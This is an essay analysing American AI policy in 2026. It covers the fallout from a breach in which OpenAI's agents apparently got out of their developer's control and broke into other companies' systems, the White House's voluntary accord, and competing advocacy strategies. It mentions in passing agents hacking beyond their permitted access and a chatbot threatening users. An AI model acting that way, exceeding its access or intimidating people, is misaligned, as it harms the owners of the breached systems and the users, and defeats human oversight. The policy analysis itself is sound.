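In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was strong by September, although people disagreed about what the problem was. For Hawley it was agents that their developers could not control, and for Trump it was a campaign to damage an American industry. The policy stream held plenty of proposals, perhaps too many, because a policy window can close when no proposal emerges as the favourite. The politics stream was the weakest. Most of the public wanted regulation, but the president and the Speaker did not, and the House was about to leave.

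Political opposition was probably enough to stop a law before November, whatever the quality of the bills. Trump and Johnson stated their opposition in public before Congress ran out of time, the calendar was known, and Leicht had predicted deadlock until the election. Kingdon's theory is usually criticized because it is easy to identify the missing stream only after seeing the result, but in this case the evidence came before the result.

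Several people acted as policy entrepreneurs. Hawley had a bill, used the breach to open an inquiry and a hearing, and pressed the leadership for a vote. Lieu promoted the Kill Switch Act and privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. But neither could decide what came to the floor. Officials instead adopted self-regulation with outside audits, which had the support of people who controlled the next step.

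OpenAI had a part in almost every stage. Its agents caused the incident, it decided when to disclose it, it helped word the employees' statement, and it signed the accord. It had also proposed annual audits in June. This fits Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh's argument that large technology companies influence problems, solutions and politics. OpenAI's involvement doesn't mean it planned the outcome, and its position was not consistent. Bores, the New York legislator, accused it of working to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts.

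In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, the venue for a decision matters. Critics of nuclear power succeeded by taking their case to institutions less friendly to the industry. In 2026 the decision on AI moved in the opposite direction, from a Congress where both parties had critics of the AI companies to a White House that wanted to win the race with China. According to Kupor, the task force was told to find a safe path without creating a bottleneck for innovation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Trahan had argued for putting responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than in the national security agencies.

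There were also signs of the opposite trend. By the end of September, members of Congress had proposed giving AI safety work to the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and a subcommittee on disaster management had investigated a software company. Similar competition between committees and agencies preceded the collapse of the old nuclear regime. But it can also leave no one clearly responsible for an issue, so it is a sign of instability but does not mean strict rules will follow.

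The result clearly favoured voluntary measures, as RAND's panel would have expected, and the accord introduced outside audits by making them voluntary. But both theories predict more success after an incident for a mild bill that is ready, and Congress did not pass even a reporting law. Four and a half months is a short test, though, since Congress took longer than that to respond to the Elixir deaths and the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

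### The case that the accord was coming anyway

The incidents may have changed less than this sequence of events suggests. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) followed similar promises from seven companies that July, which no disaster had prompted. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* listed voluntary commitments to the White House among the existing building blocks of a safety framework seven weeks before the company disclosed the breach. Presidents of both parties had used voluntary commitments, which are quick, need no votes and suit the companies.

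The Trump administration had also started to change course in the spring, after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model on 7 April. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported in early May that the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) cites reports from the same week that the White House was considering a group to oversee testing before release. Trump's June executive order told officials to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). By October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

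Some of this was compulsory. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Federal officials held back these frontier models in the two months before the breach became widely known, using powers they already had, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did after Three Mile Island. In practice this was close to licensing, which most experts thought was politically infeasible, though officials published few rules.

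On this reading, the gradual growth of AI's hacking abilities moved the White House, and the breach was one more example of that growth. The strongest evidence is that the venue had shifted by June. The administration also had a group that favoured some oversight, which Curi identifies with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles. It had sceptics too, including Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon.

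The incidents help explain the accord's content. The June order dealt with government access to models before release, whereas the accord covers training and testing inside companies, where the breach occurred. It specifically mentions models that hack into systems or access them in unintended ways, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed testing incidents of that sort. The timing also suggests that the incidents had an influence, since the president was calling the danger a hoax on 14 September and signed an agreement on how to control it 15 days later.

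The incidents therefore probably explain the accord's timing and some of its contents. It was voluntary because the administration had preferred a voluntary approach throughout. Without the breach, the White House might well still have announced promises in late 2026, perhaps with more about access for government testers and less about auditors and boards. There is no way to check this, because the warnings from employees, the approaching election and the breach all came within the same ten weeks.

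### What the election left open

The new Congress meets in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for its clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda. It predicts hearings, document requests and subpoenas on how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and on whether changes of leadership and staff have weakened the federal office that tests them. None of these needs the president's consent. Altman was able to decline an invitation in September, but a committee can issue a subpoena if its majority agrees. WilmerHale also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress and regulators, which suggests that breaking a promise could hurt a company even if no law required it to keep that promise.

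The president can veto a strict law. In the Senate, Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster but 11 to override a veto. In the House, an override takes 290 votes if everyone votes. WilmerHale counted 256 House seats for the Democrats with a few races undecided, so they would need up to 34 Republican votes. Hawley's interest in testing and liability makes the support of four Republican senators conceivable for some bills, but 11 would be much harder to find while Trump opposes regulation.

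The veto favors a mild bill. Trump has asked Congress to override state AI laws, and the accord allows for later legislation, so he might sign a bill that put the accord's audits into law in exchange for preemption. Democrats would have to decide whether a federal audit rule was worth giving up stricter state laws in the future. The task force will add its own recommendations. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of cybersecurity risks, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control over models. Kupor thought the result might be regulation divided among several agencies.

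Companies that try to slow down together without a law also risk antitrust lawsuits. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

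The legal risk depends on what the companies do. Courts usually protect competitors who jointly ask the government for something, and "Pacing the Frontier" was a request to the government. The state sponsors wanted the companies to negotiate limits with each other, which is much closer to what antitrust law prohibits, even if the purpose is safety. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The suit makes a voluntary slowdown harder to arrange. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing a limit itself, since developers could obey the law without any agreement with their rivals, but the president's opposition makes such a limit harder to pass.

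## Competing advice on what advocates should do

With a Democratic Congress and a president likely to veto strict rules, people who want AI regulated give each other conflicting advice about what to ask for. Their opponents think most strict proposals are mistaken. Much of this disagreement is about how politics works, and there is at least some evidence on most of the claims involved.

### Pass modest laws and build on them

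The most cautious advice is to pass transparency measures now and strengthen them later. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and its supporters included unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *California Is Getting Its AI Act Together* calls the state's 2025 AI laws "important strides off the starting line" and urges legislators to build on them. *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (Munoz, 2025) reports that Hamid Ekbia of Syracuse University thought SB 53 put too much of the burden on whistleblowers but was perhaps the best available given the opposition to regulation.

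Critics worry that passing a weak law reduces demand for a strong one. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* warned that if the weakened SB 1047 passed, legislators would ignore AI in later sessions because they believed it "took care of all that". Newsom vetoed the bill, so this prediction was never tested.

Modest rules have sometimes preceded stronger ones and sometimes blocked them. Disclosure rules for toxic chemicals came before stricter rules on accidents, while the mild warning on cigarette packets blocked stronger warnings. In frontier AI, Illinois added annual audits to the California and New York model within ten months of SB 53 becoming law, which is the best evidence that modest laws can lead to stronger ones. But Illinois had no earlier frontier law of its own, so its legislators had no reason to feel they had already dealt with the problem. Whether California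 and New York strengthen their existing laws will be a better test. None of the three states has yet moved from requiring information to having the power to stop a model.

An analysis from Georgetown University suggests how to tell early whether disclosure rules will lead to further regulation. They can do so only if institutions study the reports and act on them, and regulation will stop at disclosure if the reports change neither users' behaviour nor what regulators do. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement with them, which leaves plenty for further regulation to add.

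Some opponents of regulation also expect one rule to lead to another. Londono, a technology analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that if the Trump administration gave up its light-touch approach, it would probably impose harsher rules when more powerful models arrived.

In the invented example at the start, the transparency rule, once adopted, was worth 1.6 points of risk reduction (an 80% chance of lasting, times two points), and the licensing rule was worth 10. Passing the transparency rule would therefore be a mistake only if it lowered licensing's chance of adoption by more than 16 percentage points. Licensing had only a 13.4% chance, so the transparency rule would be worth passing even if it made licensing impossible. People who think a strict law has a realistic chance have more reason to worry about weak laws crowding it out than people who think it is unlikely.

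California will publish its first summary of incident reports in 2027. If the summaries describe serious failures and legislators respond that SB 53 already covers them, that would be evidence against the step-by-step approach. A federal law that copied the states' transparency requirements and preempted anything stricter would be stronger evidence, because the modest state laws would then have served as the model for a law that blocked further progress.

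### Draft strict measures and wait for a window

Others advise advocates to use the quiet years to prepare for a crisis. gabsherm notes that the 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal, and that the government implemented about 80% of the cyber commission's recommendations within five years. A short draft can shape a negotiation without determining its outcome. In 2008 Congress added oversight that the Treasury had not requested, and the House still voted down the first version.

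In gabsherm's view, AI safety advocates already have proposals but lack relationships with the congressional staff who write bills. Industry has more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

A related argument is that many proposals are "orphaned policies", which researchers have published but nobody has turned into legal text or taken to legislators. One advocacy group estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates. A list of eleven such policies included an antitrust waiver for safety talks, which was first proposed in 2021, but nobody had written a letter for an official to sign. It also included compulsory insurance, for which nobody had worked out how much cover a developer should carry, and a ban on autonomous weapons, which at least 30 countries wanted but apparently none had drafted as a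 treaty.

Drafting a bill can reveal problems that a research paper misses. When the Center for AI Policy wrote a model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed new office. The Center learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an obvious candidate, did not regulate companies and did not want to start, so the Center decided the Commerce Department would need a new office.

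But in 2026 the obstacle was opposition from the president and the Speaker, not a shortage of drafts. Several bills were ready after the Hugging Face breach, and none became law. Meanwhile, two of the orphaned proposals gained powerful supporters. Anthropic's chief executive asked for the antitrust waiver, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which resembles the crisis hotline on the list. More advocates might have helped win over congressional leaders, but another finished bill would probably have made little difference that autumn.

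Advocates can also prepare a strict bill without campaigning for it before the evidence is strong. Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates had used the first policy window, which ChatGPT opened, too early. The costs of their proposals were immediate, while the benefits depended on future models. Some officials got an exaggerated idea of how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and advocates lost credibility when the evidence proved weaker. SB 1047 also united its opponents, and Leicht expected them to be better organised next time.

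He was partly right. A super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments appeared the following year, but California, New York and Illinois still passed laws. He would have preferred to use the first window for government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which he thought attracted less opposition. They were vulnerable too, since the Trump administration narrowed the American institute's mission. That institute still tests frontier models, so the early investment was not wasted.

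*Radical Optionality* develops a similar idea. Governments would prepare to regulate by building expert institutions and giving them flexible legal powers and the information they need. Taxpayers, rather than AI companies, would bear almost all of the costs. That is plausible for expertise and information, but a standing power to stop a model is a strict measure, and companies are likely to fight it even if it costs them nothing until a government uses it.

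The case for preparation would weaken if strict bills kept failing after serious incidents despite having finished texts, committed sponsors and good contacts. It would weaken further if Congress then passed laws that officials had written from scratch.

### Ask openly for a halt

Some advocates think they should call for a halt before it becomes feasible, because politicians learn what is acceptable from what people ask for. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which wants a pause on frontier development to be the default until safety research and governance catch up. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues that simply holding this position helps move the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so the argument is mainly about what politicians and commentators will take seriously.

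A stronger version of the argument is that radical demands make moderate ones easier to pass. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested something close to this in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about an activist group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged property and threw stones at company employees' cars.

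Radical tactics made the moderate group more popular by comparison, raising its average support score from 69.3 to 73.2, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical demands had no significant effect on any measure of the moderate group in that experiment, and the group making them lost support. These results count against the argument as it applies to AI, because Elmore describes petitions, volunteers and difficult conversations, which combine a radical demand with moderate tactics.

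More disruptive tactics would be risky. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment in which 8,001 French citizens read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. Reading about the extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and did not help a more moderate group. Two smaller studies covered in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) found that extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement.

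Evidence from a real campaign is more encouraging. Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupted traffic, sports events and museums, demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that the campaign drew attention to the licences and forced politicians to address them, without turning the public against climate policy. Press coverage was often hostile, and a news database's largely automated system classified far more of the articles under civil unrest than under climate change. In a separate survey of 1,415 people in Britain, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth. But the licensing demand was narrow, and the campaign's effect on support for climate activism was unclear.

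These studies mostly concern groups, and a proposed law may work differently. In six survey experiments on American policy questions, adding an extreme option made the mainstream option on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. By that logic, the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence could make compulsory testing look moderate. The bill has at least widened the debate. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects to its indefinite pause and prison sentences of up to 20 years, but concedes that politicians and the press now discuss many of Sanders's ideas openly. There is no sign yet that the wider debate has helped a milder bill to pass, and opponents can treat any regulation as a step towards the ban.

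Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI, and argues that people respond badly to messages about existential risk. The share of Americans who put AI among their top priorities rose sharply in 2026, but mostly after August, when news of the breach and the employees' warnings was also spreading.

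An advocate who thinks a halt is necessary can reasonably argue for one, regardless of how doing so affects other bills. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* defends campaigning for unpopular ideas on their merits and objects only to backing unsound ideas as a tactic.

A simple survey experiment could test the tactical claim. Researchers could show the Sanders–Casar bill to a random half of respondents, then ask all of them about the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. If those who saw the first bill were no more supportive of the second, the claim would lose its best remaining evidence. Repeating the experiment with congressional staff would be even more informative, because they help decide which bills advance.

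### Do not count on warning shots

Many people in AI safety expect a smaller disaster to persuade governments before a larger one happens. Elmore thinks this hope is callous as well as mistaken. She argues that an event works as a warning only if it gives people information they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous, they can recognise it quickly, and it suggests what to do next.

She imagines an AI system that controls equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. At first the hospitals report separate accidents, such as a power failure in one and a bad software update in another. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have made up their minds or lost interest. Others start a debate about end-of-life care.

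Her own warning was seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation. She already knew why linguists doubted that training alone could achieve this, so she concluded that human-level AI might be close and changed careers. People without that background saw the same program and mostly carried on as before.

Leicht adds in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that the shock may never come in a useful form. Good safeguards could prevent small harms while determined groups still find a way to cause large ones. Jobs might disappear too gradually to make headlines. Investigators might take months to discover that AI helped with a cyberattack or a pandemic, and by then governments would have responded with better firewalls or vaccines. The first big scandal could also be about something else, such as a deepfake that causes a stock market panic. He thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians take positions then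 and defend them later. He advises advocates to get better at tracing AI's role in harmful events, and to build alliances with groups such as unions that may suddenly become influential.

Near misses are also hard to use as warnings, because someone who wants to continue developing AI can always point out that nothing terrible happened. A reply to Elmore quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, some people saw a sign of future danger, but many found it funny because the chatbot could not carry out the threats.

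Others think this is too pessimistic. Stefan Torges replied to Elmore that research on punctuated equilibrium gives some support to the idea that shocks open policy windows, and that the release of ChatGPT led to a lot of policymaking, even if little of it lasted. He agreed that using a window takes preparation, so they disagree partly about emphasis.

Neither side's account fully fits the 2026 breach. The breach caused limited damage but led to bills, a Senate hearing and a White House agreement, whereas Leicht had written that near misses attract very little political attention. It met Elmore's second condition unusually well, because OpenAI itself said its agents were responsible. Her third condition was not met, because the AI companies' employees, state legislators and members of Congress all asked for different things.

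According to a 2026 theory, people compare AI with the wrong past cases. Politicians could wait for a disaster before regulating drugs or oil tankers because their own lives were seldom at risk. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, so once they understand this, they should treat the threat like a possible war with a rival power. On this view, a better comparison is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

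This theory explains why a disaster might be unnecessary, but in the nuclear case, governments that understood the danger raced to build the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on terms and built thousands of weapons. The theory also works only if politicians believe AI is dangerous, and the president called the danger a hoax. One commenter objected that most people change their minds after something visceral, not after an abstract prediction.

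Gradual persuasion has had some success. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But that is only about 7% of Congress, and members who discuss the risk wouldn't necessarily vote for a strict measure.

Elmore's argument is hard to disprove after the fact, because she could say that people who responded to an event must have been prepared and those who ignored it were not. To test it, researchers would have to measure preparation in advance, by surveying the same people before and after an incident. If those who had never worried about AI changed their views as much as those who had, preparation would matter less than she thinks. A strict law passed soon after an incident, in a country where few people had campaigned for it, would count against both her and Leicht.

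### Oppose strict measures on their merits

Many opponents think strict measures fail because they are bad policy, and that the right strategy is to keep defeating them. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine 2025) uses research on regulation and innovation to argue that state and local rules have large hidden costs in products and growth that people never see. The R Street Institute cites a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032 to show how much is at stake, and points out that Sanders wants to fund public programmes from an industry that his ban would shrink.

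The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World’s Next Tech Revolution* credits light regulation for the success of American technology companies and argues that rules based on model size or computing power favour large firms over newcomers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* adds that most supposed AI harms are familiar legal problems in a new form, which courts can handle through negligence and product liability law. Republican leaders mainly object that a halt would give China the lead, but this objection is much weaker against testing or reporting rules.

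The argument about costs is reasonable, but the costs are hard to measure. American technology companies also benefited from a large domestic market and plentiful investment, so their success doesn't show how much regulation would have cost. Estimates of the costs of strict drug laws are still in dispute decades later. A computing threshold can harm newcomers, but it can also protect them, because a start-up training smaller models has no duties until it reaches the threshold.

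Existing law works well for moderate harms. The suit against OpenAI over its agents' break-ins will show whether a court can restrain a developer without a new statute. Liability works poorly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but a developer worth $1 trillion expects to lose at most $10 billion. Liability therefore gives the developer at most a tenth of the incentive it should have.

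The claim that the harms are unproven was stronger in 2025, before a developer lost control of its agents and they broke into other companies' systems. Opponents can fairly reply that this was a computer intrusion with limited damage, and that nobody has yet seen an AI system cause mass deaths. Whether a government should wait for proof depends on whether it could still act once the proof arrived.

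A measure's political failure is weak evidence that it was a bad idea. By mid-2026, screening of synthetic DNA orders was still not mandatory and New York had dropped whistleblower protection, although both would cost companies little. The passage of a law also does not prove that it was wise.

These opponents support some AI laws. Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure rather than approval before release, and expects the resulting reports to help legislators write better rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, thinks a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry if it preempts state laws. After the election, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argued that the threat of a veto gave Congress an opening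 to pass light-touch rules. Supporters of modest laws could vote for the same bill, hoping to strengthen it later, but the preemption clause would determine which side benefited more.

Experience with strict rules could count against the opponents' view. The European Commission can now ask a developer to withdraw a model, and American officials delayed several releases in the summer of 2026. If investment and research do not slow under such powers, and Chinese developers do not become more competitive as a result, the opponents' predictions will look exaggerated. A serious harm that courts could neither prevent nor compensate would also weaken the case for relying on existing law.
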